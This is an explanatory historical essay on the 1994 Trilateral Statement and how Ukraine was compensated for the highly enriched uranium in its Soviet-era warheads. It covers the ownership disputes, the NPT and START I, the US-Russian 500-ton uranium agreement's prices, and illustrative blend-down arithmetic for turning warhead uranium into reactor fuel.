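# How Ukraine was compensated for the uranium in its nuclear warheads under the 1994 Trilateral Statement

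## Background: the warheads in Ukraine and the uranium inside them

The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. In it, Ukraine agreed to send Russia the Soviet nuclear warheads still on Ukrainian territory. As part of the exchange, Russia was to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in those warheads by delivering fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations.

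### The arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, only Russia and the United States had more nuclear weapons on their territory than Ukraine. The former American diplomat Steven Pifer (2011) lists the arsenal in *The Trilateral Process*. Silos in southern and western Ukraine held 176 intercontinental ballistic missiles. Forty-six were SS-24s, a fairly modern type built in Ukraine, with ten warheads each. The other 130 were older SS-19s with six warheads each, for a total of 1,240 warheads on missiles. Ukraine also had 44 strategic bombers (19 Tu-160s and 25 Tu-95s), and each could carry six to twelve nuclear-armed cruise missiles.

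Ukraine's territory held about 1,900 strategic warheads, meaning warheads for long-range missiles or bombers. Britain, France and China together had considerably fewer. Pifer also cites a participant in a closed 2008 workshop of former negotiators, who counted 1,272 warheads for the missiles and 672 for the bombers, or 1,944 in all. The 32 missile warheads beyond the 1,240 were probably spares, since storage bunkers in Ukraine held some. More than half of the strategic warheads outside Russia were in Ukraine, based on the total of 3,429 in the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Most of the rest were in Kazakhstan, and Belarus had 81 single-warhead missiles.

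The number of tactical warheads, those for shorter-range weapons, is much less certain. Pifer uses a White House figure of some 2,500 and notes that other writers go as high as 4,000. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives a range of 2,650 to 4,200. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, spoke of 2,200 in February 1992. The weapons had all gone to Russia by May 1992, before the two countries had agreed on any payment for them. Ukraine later asked for compensation for their uranium too, but these estimates differ by a factor of almost two, which makes them a poor basis for calculating the amount.

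Ukraine had physical custody of the strategic warheads. Ukrainian troops alone guarded the storage bunkers, though American officials assumed until the autumn of 1993 that Russian soldiers did. However, Ukraine did not have the codes to launch the missiles, and it disputed with Russia who owned the warheads.

### How a warhead becomes reactor fuel

Mined uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope whose nuclei split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction in a bomb or an ordinary power reactor. Enrichment plants raise that share, slowly and at great expense. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU). Soviet-type power reactors use LEU enriched to roughly 4 percent.

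So bomb uranium and reactor uranium are the same metal with the same two main isotopes in different proportions, and one can turn the first into the second by dilution. Engineers call this blending down: they mix HEU with uranium of much lower enrichment until the share of uranium-235 falls to the level a reactor needs. The arithmetic is simple, because mixing neither creates nor destroys uranium-235. If *H* tonnes of HEU with enrichment *h* go into a blend with diluting uranium of enrichment *b*, and the product is to have enrichment *p*, then the quantity of product *P* must satisfy

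*hH* + *b*(*P* − *H*) = *pP*, and so *P* = *H*(*h* − *b*)/(*p* − *b*).

Diluting one tonne of 93 percent HEU to 3.6 percent with natural uranium at 0.7 percent gives (93 − 0.7) / (3.6 − 0.7), or nearly 32 tonnes of LEU. That is close to the terms on which Russia agreed to sell the United States LEU from 500 tonnes of its weapons uranium. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky 1995) records a reduction from 93 to 3.6 percent, with 310 tonnes of LEU from every 10 tonnes of HEU. The yield depends on the enrichment levels, and diluting 90 percent uranium to 4 percent in the same way gives about 27 tonnes of LEU per tonne of HEU.

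The Soviet state had already paid for enrichment, the expensive step. The remaining work was to take the warhead apart, convert the metal chemically, blend it down to low-enriched uranium (LEU), press the LEU into ceramic pellets and seal the pellets in metal rods. The finished rods are bundled into fuel assemblies, which are ready to load into a reactor. Blending also helps disarmament, since nobody can make a bomb from 4 percent uranium without enriching it again.

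Some of the warheads also contained plutonium. Pifer explains that plutonium, unlike HEU, had no legal commercial value, so the negotiators discussed payment only for the uranium.

Ukraine could not dismantle the warheads itself. Kravchuk said in January 1992 that the former Soviet Union had just one specialised centre for destroying nuclear missiles, in the Urals. In November 1993 eleven Russian weapons experts declared that only the Russian plants that had made the warheads could dismantle them safely. The experts had an obvious interest in saying so, but Ukraine had no such plant, so it would have to go through Russia to get any value from the uranium.

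### A poor country with a large fuel bill

Ukraine's economy was severely weak during the negotiations. Its official national output fell by almost half between 1990 and 1994, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). The central authorities printed money and handed out cheap credit, and the economists Åslund and de Ménil calculate that prices rose by 10,200 percent from December 1992 to December 1993.

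Energy was the most painful problem. Soviet planners had built Ukrainian industry around fuel at a small fraction of world prices, and Ukraine got nearly all of its oil and most of its gas from Russia. By September 1993 it was paying about 80 percent of the world price. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Ukraine had fallen $2.5 billion behind on its oil and gas payments and that Moscow had recently cut deliveries. Pifer puts the debt for gas alone at $1.5 to 2 billion at the time. That winter Ukraine could afford only 2 million of the 8 million tonnes of oil that Russia had offered at subsidised prices. The Los Angeles Times' *With Little Cash and Less Oil, Ukraine Shivers as Economy Shrinks* described unheated buildings and street lights that went out at nine in the evening.

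Energoatom, the state company that runs Ukraine's nuclear power stations, says that at independence they were also completely dependent, technologically, on a single Russian fuel supplier. Operators have to replace part of a reactor's fuel every year, so a promise of fuel assemblies had definite value for Ukraine, perhaps more than a promise of cash from a Russian government that was short of money.

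Ukraine did have some leverage over Russia, from its gas pipelines and from the warheads. The pipelines carried over four fifths of Russia's gas exports to countries further west, as Pifer points out, so Moscow had to be careful about cutting off Ukraine's gas.

### The treaties, and why both powers wanted the warheads in Russia

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each. In 1990 each side had deployed more than 10,000 warheads. The treaty was written for two parties and allowed seven years for the reductions, but the Soviet Union ceased to exist within five months.

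The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises only five countries as nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its nuclear materials. Ukraine could therefore join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even though it had nuclear missiles in silos on its territory.

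The Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan parties to START I in place of the Soviet Union. It also bound the last three to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter to President George H. W. Bush, Kravchuk promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine within seven years.

Russia's parliament ratified START I in November 1992 on the condition that the treaty would not take effect until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the NPT. A delay in Kyiv could therefore hold up both START I and a second treaty, START II, which could not take effect before the first. START II would cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and ban land-based missiles with several warheads, the Soviet weapons that had worried American planners most since the 1970s.

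Moscow's wider aim was to be the only nuclear power among the Soviet successor states. It first tried to keep the strategic forces under a joint command of the new Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics. When that failed, it turned to gathering all the warheads in Russia. Washington also concluded that Russia should be the only nuclear successor state, though its officials were less united. Some in the Bush administration thought a Ukrainian arsenal might be a useful hedge against a resurgent Russia. James Baker, the secretary of state, saw only the danger of nuclear rivalry between Moscow and its neighbours, and no one in the government chose to oppose him. The Clinton administration kept the policy, partly because it wanted the NPT's members to extend the treaty indefinitely at a conference in 1995, where a new nuclear state would have been awkward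 to explain.

### What Ukraine wanted settled first

Ukraine had its own reasons for giving up nuclear weapons. Its parliament, the Rada, had declared for non-nuclear status in July 1990, four years after the Chornobyl reactor disaster, and after Lisbon the argument was mostly about terms. Pifer lists four questions to which the government wanted acceptable answers:

- Nuclear weapons seemed to offer some protection against Russia. What guarantees would Ukraine have for its sovereignty and its borders once they were gone?
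- The HEU in the warheads had commercial value as a source of reactor fuel. How would Ukraine make sure that it received that value?
- Destroying missiles, silos and bombers would cost a great deal while the economy was shrinking. Who would pay? In November 1993 a Ukrainian deputy prime minister put the full cost at about $3.8 billion.
- How, where and under what conditions would the weapons be eliminated?

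In March 1992 Kravchuk stopped the shipment of tactical warheads, saying that Ukraine had no assurance that Russia was destroying them. Shipments resumed the next month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe the dismantling.

### Timeline

The dates below come from Pifer and Skootsky.

- 31 July 1991: Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, sign START I.
- 1 December 1991: Ukrainians vote for independence. The Soviet Union comes to an end before the month is out.
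- 12 December 1991: The Nunn-Lugar programme, American money for securing and dismantling the former Soviet arsenal, becomes law with $400 million.
- 5 May 1992: The last tactical warheads leave Ukraine for Russia.
- 23 May 1992: Five states sign the Lisbon Protocol.
- 18 February 1993: Russia and the United States agree on the sale of uranium from 500 tonnes of Russian weapons HEU.
- 3 September 1993: The Russian and Ukrainian presidents announce a nuclear settlement at Massandra in Crimea, which collapses within weeks.
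- 18 November 1993: The Rada ratifies START I with conditions, among them that Ukraine need destroy only 42 percent of its warheads.
- 14 January 1994: Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Kravchuk sign the Trilateral Statement. The Rada drops its conditions on START I three weeks later.
- 5 December 1994: Ukraine joins the NPT at a summit in Budapest, and START I enters into force.
- 1 June 1996: By this date the last warheads have left Ukraine.

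### The Trilateral Statement in brief

The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* and its Annex, both public, committed Ukraine to transfer all nuclear warheads to Russia as quickly as possible and Russia to supply fuel assemblies over the same period. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tonnes of LEU. Ukrainian representatives would watch the dismantling of those warheads. The United States would pay Russia $60 million in advance under the 500-ton uranium agreement, to help cover transport, dismantling and fuel production, and promised Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn-Lugar assistance. Once Ukraine had joined the NPT and START I was in force, the United States and Russia would give Ukraine assurances about its independence and existing borders, and Britain was ready to do the same. The three presidents recognised that Kazakhstan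 and Belarus should also have compensation for their warheads. Neither document mentioned the tactical warheads that Ukraine had already given up, which the governments dealt with in private letters.

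## What Ukraine was entitled to: the weapons or the value of their uranium

In the Trilateral Statement, Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in warheads that, in Moscow's view, Ukraine had never owned. Ukraine's parliament believed that Ukraine did own them, and reaffirmed this in a vote ten months later. The governments could still make a deal because they only had to agree on who should benefit from the uranium.

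### Custody, launch, ownership and value

"Having" a nuclear weapon can mean several things, and in 1993 they did not all belong to the same country.

Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons, meaning that it guarded them and could move them or stop others from moving them. Apart from the Black Sea Fleet, all military personnel in the country had sworn loyalty to Ukraine, and Pifer notes that they ran the launch posts and the bombers as well as the bunkers. Yevgeny Maslin, a Russian general responsible for nuclear munitions, conceded in September 1993 that Ukraine had "full control" of the weapons, though it could not launch them. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* records that in October Ukrainian customs officials held two warheads at a railway station near Kyiv for over two weeks because the export papers did not confirm that Russia would pay for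 them.

Russia held most, perhaps all, of the power to launch the weapons. Under agreements of December 1991, the Russian president was to decide on any use of nuclear weapons jointly with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, over a special telephone line. Yeltsin allegedly then signed a secret decree that let him act alone in an emergency, according to Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*. Moscow and Kyiv both later said that a launch from Ukraine needed orders from both presidents. But Moscow held the codes, and a Ukrainian designer of missile guidance systems told Kravchuk's Defence Council in April 1992 that nobody could add a "blocking button" without Russian consent. The Russians had also removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage.

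Russia and Ukraine each claimed legal ownership of the warheads, meaning the recognised right to keep, sell or destroy them and to stop others from doing so.

A right to the uranium's economic value is narrower than ownership of the weapons. Its holder can demand what the uranium is worth, but cannot insist on keeping the weapons or decide what happens to them. In January 1993 Russia offered Ukraine reactor fuel on roughly this basis, while denying that Ukraine owned the warheads.

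### Ukraine's case for ownership

Ukraine's argument depended on its being an heir to the Soviet Union. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Ukraine is a successor state of the Soviet Union, with the same standing as Russia.
2. Successor states share Soviet state property, each taking what is on its own territory.
3. The warheads in Ukraine were Soviet state property.
4. Therefore Ukraine owns them.

Vyacheslav Chornovil, leader of the national-democratic party Rukh, made the claim in September 1991, before the Soviet Union ended. The government took it up on 11 December 1992, when the Foreign Ministry sent a memorandum to the embassies in Kyiv. The ministry held that, as equal successors to the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all had "undeniable rights" to become nuclear states, and had chosen to put their nuclear forces under the Commonwealth of Independent States. It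 added that Ukraine still intended to give the weapons up.

The ministry also asserted a "right to own all components of nuclear warheads" on Ukrainian territory. According to Yuri Dubinin, who led the Russian side in the talks, the ministry chose this wording deliberately. The NPT refers to "nuclear weapons" and "other nuclear explosive devices", so a claim to components might pass for something less than a claim to weapons. Dubinin (2018), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Ambitions*, was unconvinced by the distinction, since the components are what one needs to build the device. When talks opened at Irpin, near Kyiv, on 26 January 1993, Ukraine's chief negotiator, the environment minister Yuriy Kostenko, went further and claimed a right to own the "nuclear munitions" themselves. His delegation then asked the Russians to keep the statement quiet.

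Members of parliament claimed ownership more openly. On 27 April 1993, 162 of the Rada's 450 deputies, including Kostenko, signed a statement describing Ukraine as "de facto and de jure, an owner" of nuclear weapons. They wanted the Rada to confirm this before it discussed START I. They argued in part that Ukraine could not take on a duty to eliminate missiles, bombers and warheads it did not own. This argument is not very convincing, because a state can promise to get rid of someone else's property on its territory and needs only custody of it to keep the promise.

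On 2 July the Rada went further and adopted, by 226 votes to 15, a foreign policy doctrine under which Ukraine had "acquired its own nuclear weapons for historical reasons" but would not use them. The Independent reported that the Foreign Ministry and several deputies thought the vote had violated parliamentary procedure. But five days after the vote, Kravchuk said that Ukraine must own the weapons "pending their destruction".

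The four-step argument was stronger than the deputies' version of it. The Lisbon Protocol, which Russia signed, supported the first premise by making Ukraine a party to START I as a successor state. The Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993) relied on the same status when it ratified the treaty with conditions that November. But Russia had recognised Ukraine as a successor only for the purposes of START I, and Pifer knows of no other legal document in which it did so.

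For the second premise, the Rada cited the 1983 Vienna Convention on the succession of states. Practice also supported it, since Ukraine's succession to the Soviet Union's conventional forces was recognized, as Budjeryn (2014) points out in *Looking Back*. Russia even came to treat the missiles and bombers as Ukrainian property, which spared it the cost of destroying them. This left Moscow arguing that Ukraine owned the missiles but Russia owned the warheads on them, a position it could defend only with a reason that applied to warheads alone.

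### Russia's objection, and the temporary nuclear state

Russia used the NPT to argue against Ukraine's claim to own the weapons. Dubinin replied to Kostenko at Irpin that a state which owns nuclear weapons is a nuclear power. By that reasoning, the claim was a retreat from what Ukraine had declared in 1990 and promised at Lisbon. The NPT also forbids a nuclear-weapon state to transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help a non-nuclear state obtain them, so Russia could not take part in changing Ukraine's status. Russian diplomats added that the treaty had no procedure for a new nuclear state to join, even one giving up its weapons.

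None of this contradicts the three premises. If owning warheads makes a state a nuclear power, then Ukraine could not both own them and join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, but that does not establish which of the two it had to give up. But Russia also disputed the inheritance directly, claiming that international treaties made it the only successor to the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The two countries had already exchanged contradictory notes at Lisbon in May 1992. Russia wrote that it considered Ukraine non-nuclear from the moment of signing, while Ukraine wrote that it was voluntarily giving up a legitimate right to the weapons and would want security guarantees in exchange.

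Kravchuk and the Foreign Ministry replied to the treaty argument that Ukraine could own the weapons without being a nuclear power. They said its ownership was compatible with the NPT because it did not seek operational control. Budjeryn describes their idea as "legal possession without operational control", which fell between the treaty's two categories of member. At a Rada hearing in March 1993, speakers argued that the 1990 declaration of non-nuclear status had only expressed an intention for the future. That may be a fair reading of the declaration, but it does not address Ukraine's commitments under the Lisbon Protocol.

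Other Ukrainian officials accepted calling Ukraine a nuclear state for a limited time. Leonid Kuchma, then prime minister, said in June 1993 that Ukraine must confirm itself "temporarily as a nuclear state". The next month the defence minister, Kostyantyn Morozov, went to Washington and, according to Dubinin, sought recognition of a "transitional nuclear status" but did not get it.

The idea was partly accurate as a description, since Ukraine had inherited weapons it had promised to give up. But the NPT has no such category, and Moscow warned that countries close to building a bomb could use the precedent. It was also unclear how long "temporary" would be. Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired the Rada's foreign affairs committee, wanted to keep the 46 SS-24 missiles at least until 1995 and expected some weapons to remain after that. Outsiders could hardly tell whether Ukraine was claiming payment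 or the right to keep an arsenal.

Later research suggests that Ukraine did not claim ownership of the warheads mainly to keep an arsenal. Sinovets and Budjeryn found very little evidence in Ukrainian and American archives that Kyiv wanted a deterrent against Russia. At the Defence Council meeting in April 1992, the experts discussed safety, cost and using the uranium in Ukrainian reactors. Budjeryn (2022), in *Proliferation and Succession*, also concludes that the ownership claims were not an attempt to keep a deterrent. Many records are still secret, so this conclusion could change.

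In an earlier article, Budjeryn traces the claim more to a demand for equality with Russia than to a wish for money. That seems right about Chornovil, but less obviously so about the whole Rada. Serhiy Holovaty, an influential deputy, said in January 1992 that his colleagues did not care where the weapons were aimed, but knew that "they must get something for them".

The dispute delayed an urgently needed agreement on warhead safety. In early 1993 Russia proposed that it keep maintaining the warheads while Ukraine provided security and access for Russian specialists. Ukraine's counter-draft would have required Russia to recognise Ukraine's ownership first, and the two sides reached no agreement in those talks.

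### The American position and the wording of the Statement

American officials tended to agree with Russia about who owned the weapons, but they were less dogmatic and mostly tried to avoid the subject. They were firm, however, that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the HEU in the weapons, whoever owned them. Soon after Washington and Moscow concluded the 500-ton uranium agreement in February 1993, the Americans told the Russians that carrying it out would require fair compensation for Kyiv. Pifer reports that the officials believed Ukraine had a right to the uranium's value, but he gives no legal argument for it. They may have been thinking as much about how to get Ukraine to transfer the warheads as about any theory of property.

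Russia could accept the American view because it was already offering fuel. By August 1993, when Dubinin settled most of the terms in Kyiv, the Ukrainians had stopped mentioning a right to own the weapons. That deal collapsed after the Massandra summit, but the negotiators continued to treat the value of the uranium as a separate question from who owned the weapons.

The Americans drafted the Trilateral Statement, and its wording avoids specifying who owned the warheads. In the text printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement by the Presidents of the United States, Russia, and Ukraine* (1994), the three presidents call it important to compensate the states concerned for "the value" of the HEU in warheads "located on their territories". The payment is for value, and "located" describes only where the warheads were, which nobody disputed. Ukraine's warheads are to be "transferred"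 to Russia, whereas "returned" would have suggested that they had been Russian all along and "sold" would have suggested that they were Ukrainian.

The Annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* follows the same pattern. Ukraine is to eliminate the weapons "located on its territory". Russia is to service the warheads while Ukraine provides the conditions for the work, much as Russia had proposed a year earlier. No clause addresses ownership, so neither side had to retract its position. Budjeryn reads the Statement as effectively recognizing that Ukraine was entitled to compensation for giving up the weapons. That reading is fair, but the Statement recognizes only a right to payment.

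Because entitlement depended on where the weapons were located, Kazakhstan and Belarus also qualified, and the presidents named both. Neither had publicly claimed nuclear status. In February 1993 the chairman of Belarus's parliament, Stanislav Shushkevich, described Russia as the owner of the weapons, and the country's foreign minister said that Belarus did not claim to own the uranium either. Yet Belarus was planning talks with Russia that month on compensation for the uranium.

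### Can a state be owed the value of something it does not own?

Belarus's position was consistent, just as a sister can be owed her share of the family house's value even if her brother keeps the house. The post-Soviet states bargained over other property in a comparable way. Russia's "zero-zero" proposal was to take on all the Soviet Union's foreign debts in exchange for the other republics' shares of its foreign assets, including embassies and gold. Ukraine opposed this more strongly than any other republic. At Massandra, Kravchuk agreed to sell Ukraine's part of the Black Sea Fleet in exchange for cancelling $2.5 billion of energy debt. Later in the 1990s, Russia bought some of the SS-19 missiles and bombers from Ukraine, usually by writing down debt.

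These comparisons are limited because Russia accepted that the bombers it bought were Ukrainian, but it never accepted this about the warheads. Ukraine's right to the warheads' value therefore needs some other basis.

Inheritance poorly explains Ukraine's entitlement to the value of the uranium. If the Soviet republics were equal heirs, each would be entitled to a share of all the Soviet weapons uranium, most of which was in Russia, and even republics with no warheads would have a claim. Under the Statement, each state instead receives the value of the uranium that was on its own soil. This is very close to the second premise of Ukraine's ownership argument, and a sceptic could say that the negotiators had accepted ownership without calling it that.

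A more cynical reading is that Russia was paying for cooperation and calling it compensation. Its handling of the tactical warheads supports this reading. The Soviet army had kept these warheads in most of the fifteen republics, and Russia would agree to compensate Ukraine for its share only in private, because it feared the other republics would ask for the same. If Russia had been acting on a principle of entitlement, it would have compensated them too. The treatment of Belarus suggests otherwise, since the presidents included it in the compensation even though nobody saw a serious risk that it would refuse to give up its weapons. Both motives probably played a part.

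The distinction between the weapons and their uranium is a real one, because the uranium remains after a warhead is dismantled. The NPT bars a non-nuclear state from having a bomb, but not from having uranium under inspection. Once a Russian plant had turned warheads into fuel assemblies, Ukraine could own the assemblies outright without violating the treaty.

By settling for the uranium's value, Ukraine gave up an owner's freedom to choose who processed the material, look for another buyer or refuse to sell. It had to rely on whoever did the processing. In April 1992, Ukrainian nuclear experts had wanted to dismantle the warheads and blend down the uranium in Ukraine, and Kostenko was still keeping that option open at Irpin. The formula also left out the warheads' value as weapons.

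### The claim returns in November 1994

The Rada dropped its conditions on START I in February 1994 but maintained Ukraine's claim to own the weapons. On 16 November it approved Ukraine's accession to the NPT by 301 votes to 8, in a resolution that called Ukraine "the owner of the nuclear weapons which it has inherited" from the Soviet Union. Deliveries of warheads and fuel had been under way since the spring.

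Lawyers at the US State Department thought the Rada's resolution was acceptable. The United States, Russia and Britain were the NPT's depositaries, the states that receive its accession documents, and international law gave them some freedom to interpret ambiguous documents. They could therefore read the resolution as accession by a non-nuclear state, and British lawyers agreed. The Russian Foreign Ministry did not, and it announced the next day that the Rada's terms left Ukraine's status unclear. Until that status was clear, Russia would not bring START I into force or give Ukraine the promised security assurances.

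Moscow suggested a new vote, but the Americans thought that was hopeless and proposed that Ukraine's government clarify the resolution in a diplomatic note. The negotiators argued over the wording through the night before the Budapest summit and finished a few hours before the ceremony. On the morning of 5 December, Kuchma, now president, handed Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, the Rada's resolution calling Ukraine an owner of nuclear weapons, along with a note declaring that Ukraine was joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Trains continued to carry warheads out of Ukraine for another year and a half.

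## What the uranium was worth

Once the governments accepted that Ukraine had a right to the value of the uranium, they had to measure that value. Weapons uranium had no open market, and Russia kept the amount in each warhead secret. The negotiators avoided part of the difficulty by promising a quantity of fuel instead of a sum of money.

### Equivalent fuel, less costs

Russia and Ukraine worked out most of the compensation formula between themselves. In early 1993, one of their three working groups dealt only with the amount of compensation. American officials suggested that Russia compensate Ukraine by cancelling some of its energy debt, which would have required putting a dollar value on the uranium. Pifer reports that the Russians disliked this idea and preferred to supply fuel, though without much enthusiasm. Under the resulting formula, Russia would deliver fuel containing low-enriched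 uranium equivalent to the highly enriched uranium in the strategic warheads, less the cost of converting the highly enriched uranium and producing the fuel rods.

"Equivalent" cannot mean equal in weight, since a tonne of weapons uranium makes about 30 tonnes of reactor fuel. The natural reading is the amount of LEU that blending down the HEU would yield. Call that amount *P* tonnes, let a tonne of LEU be worth *v* dollars, and let conversion and fabrication cost *C* and *F* dollars. Ukraine then receives

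*N* = *P* − (*C* + *F*)/*v* tonnes of LEU, inside finished fuel.

If some warheads yield 100 tonnes of LEU worth $78 million and the work costs $19.5 million, 25 tonnes cover the costs and Ukraine gets the other 75.

Most of this formula is in physical quantities, so a fall in the price of uranium between signing and delivery would not change the *P* tonnes Russia owed before costs. The price would matter only for converting the costs into tonnes. A high LEU price helped Ukraine because it made this deduction smaller.

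The two governments may not have originally planned for compensation only in fuel. *Weapons to Fuel* (Bukharin 1994) describes the formula in the failed Massandra agreement as a mixture of cash and fuel. By January, the formula no longer included cash, at least in the public documents.

Conversion was potentially very expensive. James Timbie, a State Department adviser who took part in the diplomacy with Ukraine, explains in *Energy from Bombs* (2004) that HEU diluted with natural uranium, the obvious diluent, would not meet international specifications for reactor fuel. Enrichment concentrates uranium-234 along with uranium-235, and the high radioactivity of uranium-234 makes the fuel hard to handle. Because the Soviets had enriched some uranium recovered from spent fuel, their weapons uranium also contained uranium-236, which absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Russia solved these problems by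 taking depleted uranium left over from the Cold War, enriching it to 1.5 percent and using that as the diluent.

Enrichers measure and sell their work in separative work units (SWU). By Timbie's figures, diluting 30 tonnes of HEU takes 885 tonnes of the 1.5 percent material, and making that material takes about 4 million SWU. The resulting 915 tonnes of LEU contain about 5.5 million SWU. So Russia had to do nearly three quarters as much enrichment work as the LEU contained, and Timbie calls the process an inefficient way to make LEU.

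How much of this Russia could fairly charge to Ukraine is debatable. Bukharin puts Russia's enrichment capacity at about 13 million SWU a year and its exports at no more than 2 million, and he describes the Siberian plants as underused. Doing the work on spare centrifuges costs far less than buying it commercially. The formula does not specify which cost to use, so a Russian negotiator could defend the commercial rate and a Ukrainian negotiator could defend the cost of the electricity.

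### Why the plutonium counted for nothing

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that an average American or Russian warhead contains about 3 kg of plutonium and 15 kg of highly enriched uranium. At that rate, Ukraine's 1,900 strategic warheads held 5 to 6 tonnes of plutonium, for which Ukraine received no payment.

The reason is partly physical. Only an enrichment plant can undo the blending down of HEU, but SIPRI points out that no comparable procedure exists for plutonium. Some reactors can burn plutonium mixed with uranium, but because the two are different elements, they can be chemically separated before the fuel goes into a reactor. Plutonium therefore had no lawful buyer of the kind HEU had, and there was no "equivalent" LEU in which to pay for it.

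Russia's gain came with a potential expense, because fissile material without a buyer needs guarded storage, possibly for decades. Bukharin notes that Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy cut the planned capacity of a new storage facility from 110,000 containers to 40,000 because it expected to sell its HEU. The plutonium would have to stay in storage.

### A price from the 500-ton uranium agreement

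Calculating the deduction required a dollar value for LEU, and Kravchuk needed one to defend the bargain at home. The 500-ton uranium agreement provided that value. The Belfer Center credits the idea for the agreement to Thomas Neff, a scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed in October 1991 that the United States buy the Soviet weapons uranium as reactor fuel.

The *Russian-U.S. agreement concerning the disposition of highly enriched uranium* (1993) covers uranium with an average enrichment of at least 90 percent. Russia was to convert at least 10 tonnes a year for five years and at least 30 tonnes a year after that. The agreement leaves the price to the two sides' agents, subject to government approval. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), then government-owned, soon became the American agent.

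Washington's opening proposal, in the summer of 1992, was to pay Russia whatever the American enrichment plants saved by producing less, which was mostly electricity. The two sides settled instead on fixed prices in May 1993. Timbie recalls that the price was the last issue they resolved. For the first year, the terms were:

- $28.50 per kilogram of natural uranium
- $82.10 per SWU of enrichment work
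- $780 per kilogram of LEU enriched to 4.4 percent

The third price, $780 per kilogram of LEU, follows from the other two. The contract counted each kilogram of LEU as containing just under 10 kg of natural uranium, worth about $284, and the remaining $496 pays for about six SWU. Ten tonnes of HEU make 305 tonnes of LEU, worth $237.9 million at that price, or about $24 million per tonne of HEU. The total for all 500 tonnes is about $12 billion, the figure both Bukharin and American officials used. It assumes that the first year's price would hold for twenty years, although the parties were to review the contract annually.

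The $780 price was negotiated in a market protected by American import restrictions. In late 1991 American uranium producers and enrichment workers complained that the Soviet Union was selling uranium below fair value, and by June 1992 importers had to post a deposit of 116 percent on Russian uranium. A settlement that October allowed imports of uranium from the warheads but kept out most other Russian uranium. Bukharin gives the spot price of natural uranium in late 1993 as $31.75 per kilogram for utilities under the American restrictions and $24.75 for others, so the contract price for natural uranium was between the two. The contract price for enrichment was likewise between USEC's production cost of $60 to $75 per SWU and the market price of $100 or more.

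Bukharin also calculated that USEC would save $173 million to $217 million by using the first 10 tonnes of Russian HEU and running its own plants less, but would pay $238 million for the material. USEC's transition manager said that it would not pay a "political premium". Bukharin doubted that the price included much of one, because the official production costs probably left out a lot.

Russia also had trouble collecting the full price. Under the contract, USEC was to pay promptly for the enrichment work, worth $7.5 billion over the life of the agreement. It would pay for the natural uranium, about a third of the total value, only when it used or sold it, and the trade settlement largely prevented its sale. Ukraine was better placed because it received fuel assemblies, whose value includes both the natural uranium and the enrichment work.

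### Washington's condition

The agreement does not mention Ukraine. It provides for dividing the proceeds among the United States, Russia and their companies, and it lists uses for Russia's share, such as converting arms factories and cleaning up polluted areas. On its own, it would have let Russia sell the uranium from Ukraine's warheads and keep all the money.

The United States enforced its demand for fair compensation for Ukraine by refusing to sign the contract to buy uranium from Russia. The terms were ready in May 1993, but Timbie writes that the US government did not authorise USEC to sign until the question of Ukraine's warheads was settled. Bukharin told a conference that December that the main obstacle to the deal was uncertainty about sharing revenue with Ukraine and Kazakhstan. USEC and its Russian counterpart, Tenex, signed on 14 January 1994, the day of the Trilateral Statement.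 The contract also allowed the United States to advance Russia the $60 million promised in the Annex.

Russia was risking $12 billion in sales over a payment to Ukraine that officials put at about $1 billion. But it had a reason to resist a generous rate, since Kazakhstan was waiting to see what Ukraine got and would probably expect similar terms. The Americans were also taking a risk, because they wanted the HEU out of Russia's weapons stock as soon as possible and the delay postponed that. Timbie later considered it "inherently risky" to tie the purchase to other issues, even though it had worked in this case.

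Neither Washington nor the Trilateral Statement defined "fair" compensation. In practice, it seems to have meant the low-enriched uranium that the warheads' highly enriched uranium would yield, valued at roughly what the United States was paying Russia.

### An illustrative calculation

The Annex to the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* sets the same ten-month deadline for the delivery of fuel containing 100 tonnes of LEU and the transfer of at least 200 warheads. These quantities and the contract price allow a rough estimate of what Ukraine's uranium was worth. The estimate is only illustrative because it assumes three things the Annex does not state: that the fuel was enriched to 4.4 percent, that 100 tonnes was full payment for exactly 200 warheads, and that Russia deducted nothing for costs.

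1. Blending 90 percent HEU with 1.5 percent uranium to make 4.4 percent LEU requires (4.4 − 1.5)/(90 − 1.5), or 3.3 tonnes of HEU for every 100 tonnes of LEU.
2. Divided among 200 warheads, 3.3 tonnes is about 16 kg each.
3. At $24 million per tonne, the HEU in the 200 warheads is worth about $79 million.
4. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, or 9.5 times as many. If they all held the same average amount, they contained about 31 tonnes of HEU worth some $750 million.

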